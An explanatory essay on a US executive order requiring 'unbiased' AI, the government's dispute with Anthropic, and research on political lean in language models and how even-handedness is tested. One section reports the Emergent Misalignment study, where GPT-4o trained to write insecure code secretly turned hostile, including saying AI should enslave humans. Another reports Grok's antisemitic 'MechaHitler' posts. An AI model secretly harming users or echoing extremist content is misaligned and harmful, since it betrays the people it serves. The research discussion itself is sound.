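Before the February deadline, Mowshowitz called the confrontation "a new level of crazy" in *Anthropic and the Department of War*. He had hesitated to write about it for fear of making things worse. After the formal notice arrived in March, he called the designation illegal and "a massive escalation, purely as punishment" in *Anthropic Officially, Arbitrarily and Capriciously Designated a Supply Chain Risk*. He argued from property rights and the rule of law that the government was punishing Anthropic for using its right to say no. He also thought the deal that OpenAI signed with the department on the night of Hegseth's announcement violated the principles the department claimed it could not compromise on.

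Lin later reached much the same view of the government's motive. The D.C. Circuit's ruling contradicts Mowshowitz's view on legality, at least under § 4713.

Mowshowitz expected the formal designation to do limited damage to Anthropic because it covered only work on the department's contracts. He called the direct loss of business "nothing" next to the company's total revenue, and worried more that officials would informally press other companies to drop Anthropic. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026, an estimate that assumed the wider restrictions would also take effect.

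#### What the dispute means for the order

Mowshowitz warned in 2025 that an official could overreach by deciding which answers count as true, but that isn't what happened to Anthropic. The Democrats' phrase "pay the price" describes its case better, although Anthropic was punished for refusing contract terms and, in Lin's view, for criticizing the government in public. The administration could punish a developer it called "woke" without using the order, so the order's mild wording gives vendors little protection.

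Some supporters of the administration's AI policy opposed its treatment of Anthropic. Dean Ball had helped write the Action Plan, and Rufo had congratulated him on the order. The Foundation for American Innovation had called the plan "a giant leap in the right direction" in *Reacting to the AI Action Plan* (2025). Ball and the foundation both joined a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit.

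Lin's ruling suggests the law might limit political use of the order. The government may choose a product that suits it, so an agency could probably reject a model for giving slanted answers. Under her reasoning, the agency could not blacklist a developer for its executives' criticism of the president. But the D.C. Circuit found no constitutional violation in the designation it reviewed, so developers can't yet count on that protection when officials cite national security.

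## What does the order mean for alignment work?

The order could affect alignment work if developers change their training methods to comply with it. Mowshowitz wrote only a few sentences about this. In *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good*, he asked whether the White House would demand that models reflect its own idea of "unbiased", and thought this would be hard to do "without highly undesirable side effects". He didn't say what those would be. He also attributed models' center-left lean to the fact that they all learn from the same internet and the same "base reality".

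Mowshowitz's other remarks on alignment were asides. He wanted broader federal tests of Chinese models' alignment, and he pointed out that nobody can reliably keep an open model to "American values", because anyone can download its weights and modify them.

*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) supports the point about open models. Phan, Kim and colleagues needed only about 1,000 prompts to train Qwen3-14B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to treat left-wing and right-wing topics much more alike. Someone else could presumably train it to treat them less alike. Mowshowitz didn't go this far, but it follows that a federal test of an open model covers only the version officials tested, and a contractor might run a modified copy.

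### Where the lean comes from

If Mowshowitz is right about why models lean left, a model should already lean left after pre-training, before its developer trains it to behave like an assistant. Researchers can check this because some developers publish both the "base" model that comes out of pre-training and the finished one.

An early study gave weak evidence against Mowshowitz's view. In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 chat models, ten times each, and most of the tests placed most of the models left of center. Five base models landed near the center, about where random answers would put them. But about 42% of the base models' responses were invalid, and Rozado's automated scoring of them agreed with his own judgment only 56% of the time. He called the base result inconclusive and noted that a lean could be latent in the pre-training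 text and show up only once a model learns to answer coherently, even if the later training is politically neutral.

Later studies with better methods mostly found the same pattern. In *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) let models answer freely instead of picking from a list. They put 89 political statements to 11 models in 30 wordings and collected 88,110 responses. The base models scored around zero overall, and in all three open model families the finished versions were further left. But the base scores were unstable. One Llama base model scored moderately left when asked one way and strongly right when asked another.

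*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared models with American voters by giving base and finished versions of three models the policy questions from two large election surveys. On the scale it used, strong Democrats averaged about −3 and strong Republicans about +4 in the 2022 survey. Most base versions were near the center. The finished versions were 1.0 to 3.4 points further left, close to the average strong Democrat. The paper concluded that post-training introduces the lean or substantially amplifies it.

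The best evidence for Mowshowitz's view comes from the training data. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) used AI classifiers to sort samples from six training datasets by political slant. Most documents had none, but left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by a factor of 1.66 to 6.29. The positions expressed on eight policy issues were very similar across pre-training datasets that developers had assembled separately, which fits the idea that developers are all using the same internet. The positions in the data also correlated strongly with those of the models (0.88 on average, where 1 is a perfect correlation), and this was already true of most base models.

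Even this study's results suggest that post-training may play a role. The two post-training datasets were the most lopsided, with 6.28 and 4.46 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one. The researchers also stress that a correlation doesn't prove the data caused the models' positions.

Some of the disagreement is about measurement. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, Rozado (2025) found a mild left lean in base models with three of his four methods, but not with the kind of political test he had used the year before. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025), post-training had only a small or moderate effect on most questions and sometimes reversed the lean.

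Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, argues that the political lean of finished models may partly be an artifact of tests that force them to agree or disagree. She had two versions of a small Llama model complete 84 sentences. The base version wrote partisan text on both sides, for example that Medicare for All would "be a disaster" and that Donald Trump's presidency had been a disaster for the environment. The finished version described the arguments or the facts and took no side. Forced answers can't be the whole explanation, since Faulborn and colleagues let models answer freely and still found a lean.

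The studies support about half of Mowshowitz's explanation. The shared internet plausibly explains why models from different companies lean the same way. But much of the measured lean appears during post-training, so it isn't simply what happens "without a finger on the scale", as he put it. One reason, according to *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025), is that the goals of alignment training rest on values that correlate with left-leaning or liberal principles. Post-training may affect more than opinions. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) cites research in which finished models favored female and Black job applicants much more than base models did.

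This matters because the order bans only judgments that developers "intentionally encode". A developer whose model moved left in post-training can't blame internet text for the whole lean, but it can still say the shift was unintended. Rozado warned in 2024 against taking his results as evidence that companies insert politics deliberately, since the lean could be a by-product of the instructions they give to human raters, or of prevailing cultural norms.

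An unintended lean may also have little effect on users. Aldahoul and colleagues had voters discuss a policy issue with a model. When the model was told to argue for one side, voters' attitudes moved by more than 10 percentage points compared with ordinary conversations. Without that instruction, the researchers detected no persuasive effect. This supports Mowshowitz's view that the ordinary lean of chatbots is a minor problem, and gives the order's drafters a reason to focus on deliberate slant.

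### Can truthfulness and neutrality conflict?

Mowshowitz used "base reality" to mean that facts, as well as the internet's opinions, push models toward the center-left. If he is right, the order's two principles could conflict, because training a model to be more truthful would also make it less neutral.

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues at MIT tested something close to this in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024). In a common form of post-training, a reward model scores a language model's answers, and training pushes the language model toward answers with high scores. The researchers trained reward models to prefer true statements to false ones. Their four datasets covered science, facts from Wikipedia, questions that tend to draw false answers, and basic facts about the world. They removed the little political content they found and trained models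 of three sizes on each dataset.

These models then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic. The left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and model size, and larger models usually had a bigger gap. The left lean was strong on climate, energy and labor unions, but the right-leaning statements scored higher on taxes and the death penalty.

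The result doesn't show that left-leaning statements are truer. Many of the pairs concern values, such as how much power unions should have, which science questions can't settle. The researchers checked whether the models had just picked up on wording that false statements and right-leaning ones share. That seemed a likely explanation for only one of the four datasets, and they left the cause open. Their reward models were small and are now old, and GPT-3.5 wrote the political statements. Phan and colleagues nevertheless cite the study as a reason for developers to correct political bias separately, after other training.

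Such a correction creates a problem that Mowshowitz didn't discuss. Suppose a developer trains a model to be more accurate, as the truth-seeking principle requires, and finds that the model now favors left-leaning positions on unions. An official may call the model biased if the developer leaves it alone, but training it to move back would deliberately change its politics, which a strict official could call encoding a partisan judgment. The developer's best defense is probably that it aimed for balance and disclosed what it did.

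Correcting a model for political balance could also make it less accurate. Phan and colleagues generated a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer on each topic and rewarded the model most for answers midway between them. The midpoint may be a fair summary of the abortion debate, but on whether humans are warming the climate, it would be less accurate than one of the two answers. The researchers say that their method leaves consensus positions in place and targets only contested ones, but someone still has to decide which are which, and critics of the order were worried about the same dispute over who defines truth.

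### What else changes when a developer changes a model's politics?

The best-known evidence that training can have unexpected side effects comes from a nonpolitical experiment in the 2025 paper *Emergent Misalignment*. Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security holes without telling the user. The resulting model also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. On a selected set of questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none.

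In the same paper, the model did not turn hostile when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class, although the code was the same. This suggests that the hostile model had learned to act like an assistant that would secretly harm a user, and did so in other situations too. OpenAI researchers later found a pattern of internal activity that controlled much of this behavior, and they linked it to a "toxic persona". They largely reversed the behavior by training the model on a few hundred harmless examples.

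Steering a model's politics resembles this only in part. In both cases a developer trains on a narrow set of examples and can't be sure how much the model's other behavior will change. But a conservative or progressive opinion is not a concealed attack on the user, so there is no particular reason to expect that training on one would make a model hostile. The two cases would be more alike if an official insisted on answers that conflict with what the model has learned about the world. The model might then learn to mislead people in general, though that is a guess.

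Two studies offer some direct evidence on political training. Rozado made a "RightWingGPT" in 2024 by training GPT-3.5 on about 32,000 texts, including articles from conservative magazines, and its politics moved as he intended. His tests measured only politics, so they would have missed other changes. Phan and colleagues trained for balance instead, and report that their model stayed helpful overall. That result counts against Mowshowitz if he meant that any attempt to make a model neutral will damage it, but less against what he wrote, which was about making models match a government's view of neutrality.

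Their training did have an effect outside its target. Before the training, when the researchers made Qwen3-14B choose between outcomes for different groups of people, its choices implied that it valued the lives of every non-white group less than those of white people. Afterward, it valued the groups' lives much more equally. Most people would welcome that change, but the training prompts were about political balance, so a developer who adjusts a model's politics for a federal customer should test much more than its politics.

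### Grok in July 2025

On July 8, 2025, about two weeks before Trump signed the order, xAI's Grok posted antisemitic remarks on X, praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed posts and apologized a few days later. It blamed an update to the software that sends instructions to the bot on X, not the underlying language model. The update was live for 16 hours and included old instructions telling Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people and to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering. xAI said this led Grok to echo users' extremist posts.

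If that account is right, a few lines of instructions changed the model's behavior drastically without any retraining, so the episode was not emergent misalignment in the sense of Betley and colleagues. It is closer to political steering in one way, since a developer told its model to be less politically correct and got something far worse than bluntness. But the instruction to match users' tone may have caused much of the harm, so the episode doesn't show that making a model less "woke" makes it antisemitic. The large effect of a few instructions also matters for rules like the ban on refusals in GSA's March draft, which vendors could have met without retraining.

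In his review of the Action Plan, published about two weeks after the episode, Mowshowitz briefly warned about Grok. He supported giving agencies and the military more access to AI as long as they used models they could trust, which for him excluded Chinese models and Grok. He worried "a lot more" about officials using Grok than Chinese models, and they later used Grok widely.

xAI has kept trying to steer Grok away from "woke" answers. *From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation* (2026) mentions a leaked system prompt that told the model to "avoid any answers that are woke". The effect on its measured politics seems limited. Aldahoul and colleagues found that Grok models were on average the most conservative, but on the voter survey, every model they tested still fell on the Democratic side.

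### How developers test for even-handedness

Developers say they want neutral models. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) quotes Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave, which asks for an "unbiased and even-handed" model. It also quotes OpenAI's equivalent, which forbids the assistant to steer users toward its own agenda. The OMB memo lets agencies ask vendors for bias test results, so the quality of those tests matters for the order too.

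A common way to test a model for even-handedness is to make the same request from opposite sides. A tester might ask for one essay in favor of gun control and another in favor of gun rights, then compare them. If the model writes three persuasive paragraphs for one side and a hesitant summary for the other, it isn't even-handed, even if each answer looks reasonable by itself. Anthropic has published a set of such pairs covering 60 broad categories and nine types of task, according to *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026). OpenAI has published a test that instead scores single answers for five kinds of bias.

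Phan and colleagues wrote their own test with 50 pairs of topics, such as socialism and capitalism, or Obama and Reagan. One score measures whether the model uses similar tone and framing for both sides, and the other measures whether it gives substantive help. They use both because a model can score well on balance by hedging on everything without helping the user, or score well on helpfulness by writing a slanted argument for whatever the user wants. In one example, GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity but refused to attack Islam as a whole, offering to criticize specific doctrines and practices instead.

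They also ran Anthropic's pairs on several leading models from the first half of 2026. Higher scores are better in every column.

| Model | Similar tone and framing | Substantive help | Even-handedness on Anthropic's pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% | 82% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% | 53% |
| Qwen3-14B, before training for balance | 20.9% | 51.6% | 82% |
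| Qwen3-14B, after training for balance | 61.5% | 95.1% | 98% |

GPT-5.5 looks nearly even-handed on one test and fairly biased on the other, so a vendor could choose the test on which its model scores better, and an official could choose the other. Scores also vary between models from the same company. Among the leading models Phan and colleagues tested, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast had the best average on their two measures and xAI's Grok 4.3 had the worst.

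The same researchers tried a system prompt that Anthropic had written to make Claude more even-handed. It made Claude's answers more balanced in tone but less helpful, by about the same amount. *Prompt Governance?* (2026) criticizes the federal guidance for implicitly assuming that reading a system prompt is enough to evaluate it. This result supports that criticism, because a prompt that asks for balance can have side effects that only testing reveals.

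Paired tests don't measure whether an answer is true, so a model that misleads both sides equally would pass. The results also depend on which pairs someone chooses. Christianity and Islam have different histories and doctrines, so fair critiques of them might differ. In most of these tests, another AI model scores the answers by its own standard of balance. An overall score can also hide extremes. Aldahoul and colleagues found that models with moderate averages often gave strongly liberal answers on some issues and strongly conservative ones on others.

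These tests miss some kinds of slant. Finke and Casper report that some AI systems play down controversies about the companies that made them, which a comparison of left and right wouldn't detect. Most of the tests also use single questions, but a user may reveal a political view halfway through a long conversation, and the model may start to adapt to it.

Tam's work on the Llama model suggests this last risk is real. Using about 190,000 tweets by members of Congress, she had earlier identified a pattern in the model's internal activity that distinguishes Republican from Democratic text. Post-training left that pattern in place but mostly stopped it from affecting what the model wrote. When she strengthened the pattern as a whole, the finished model produced partisan text again. She thinks what a model infers about its user could have a similar effect over a long conversation, but she did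 not test this, and she studied only one small model from 2024.
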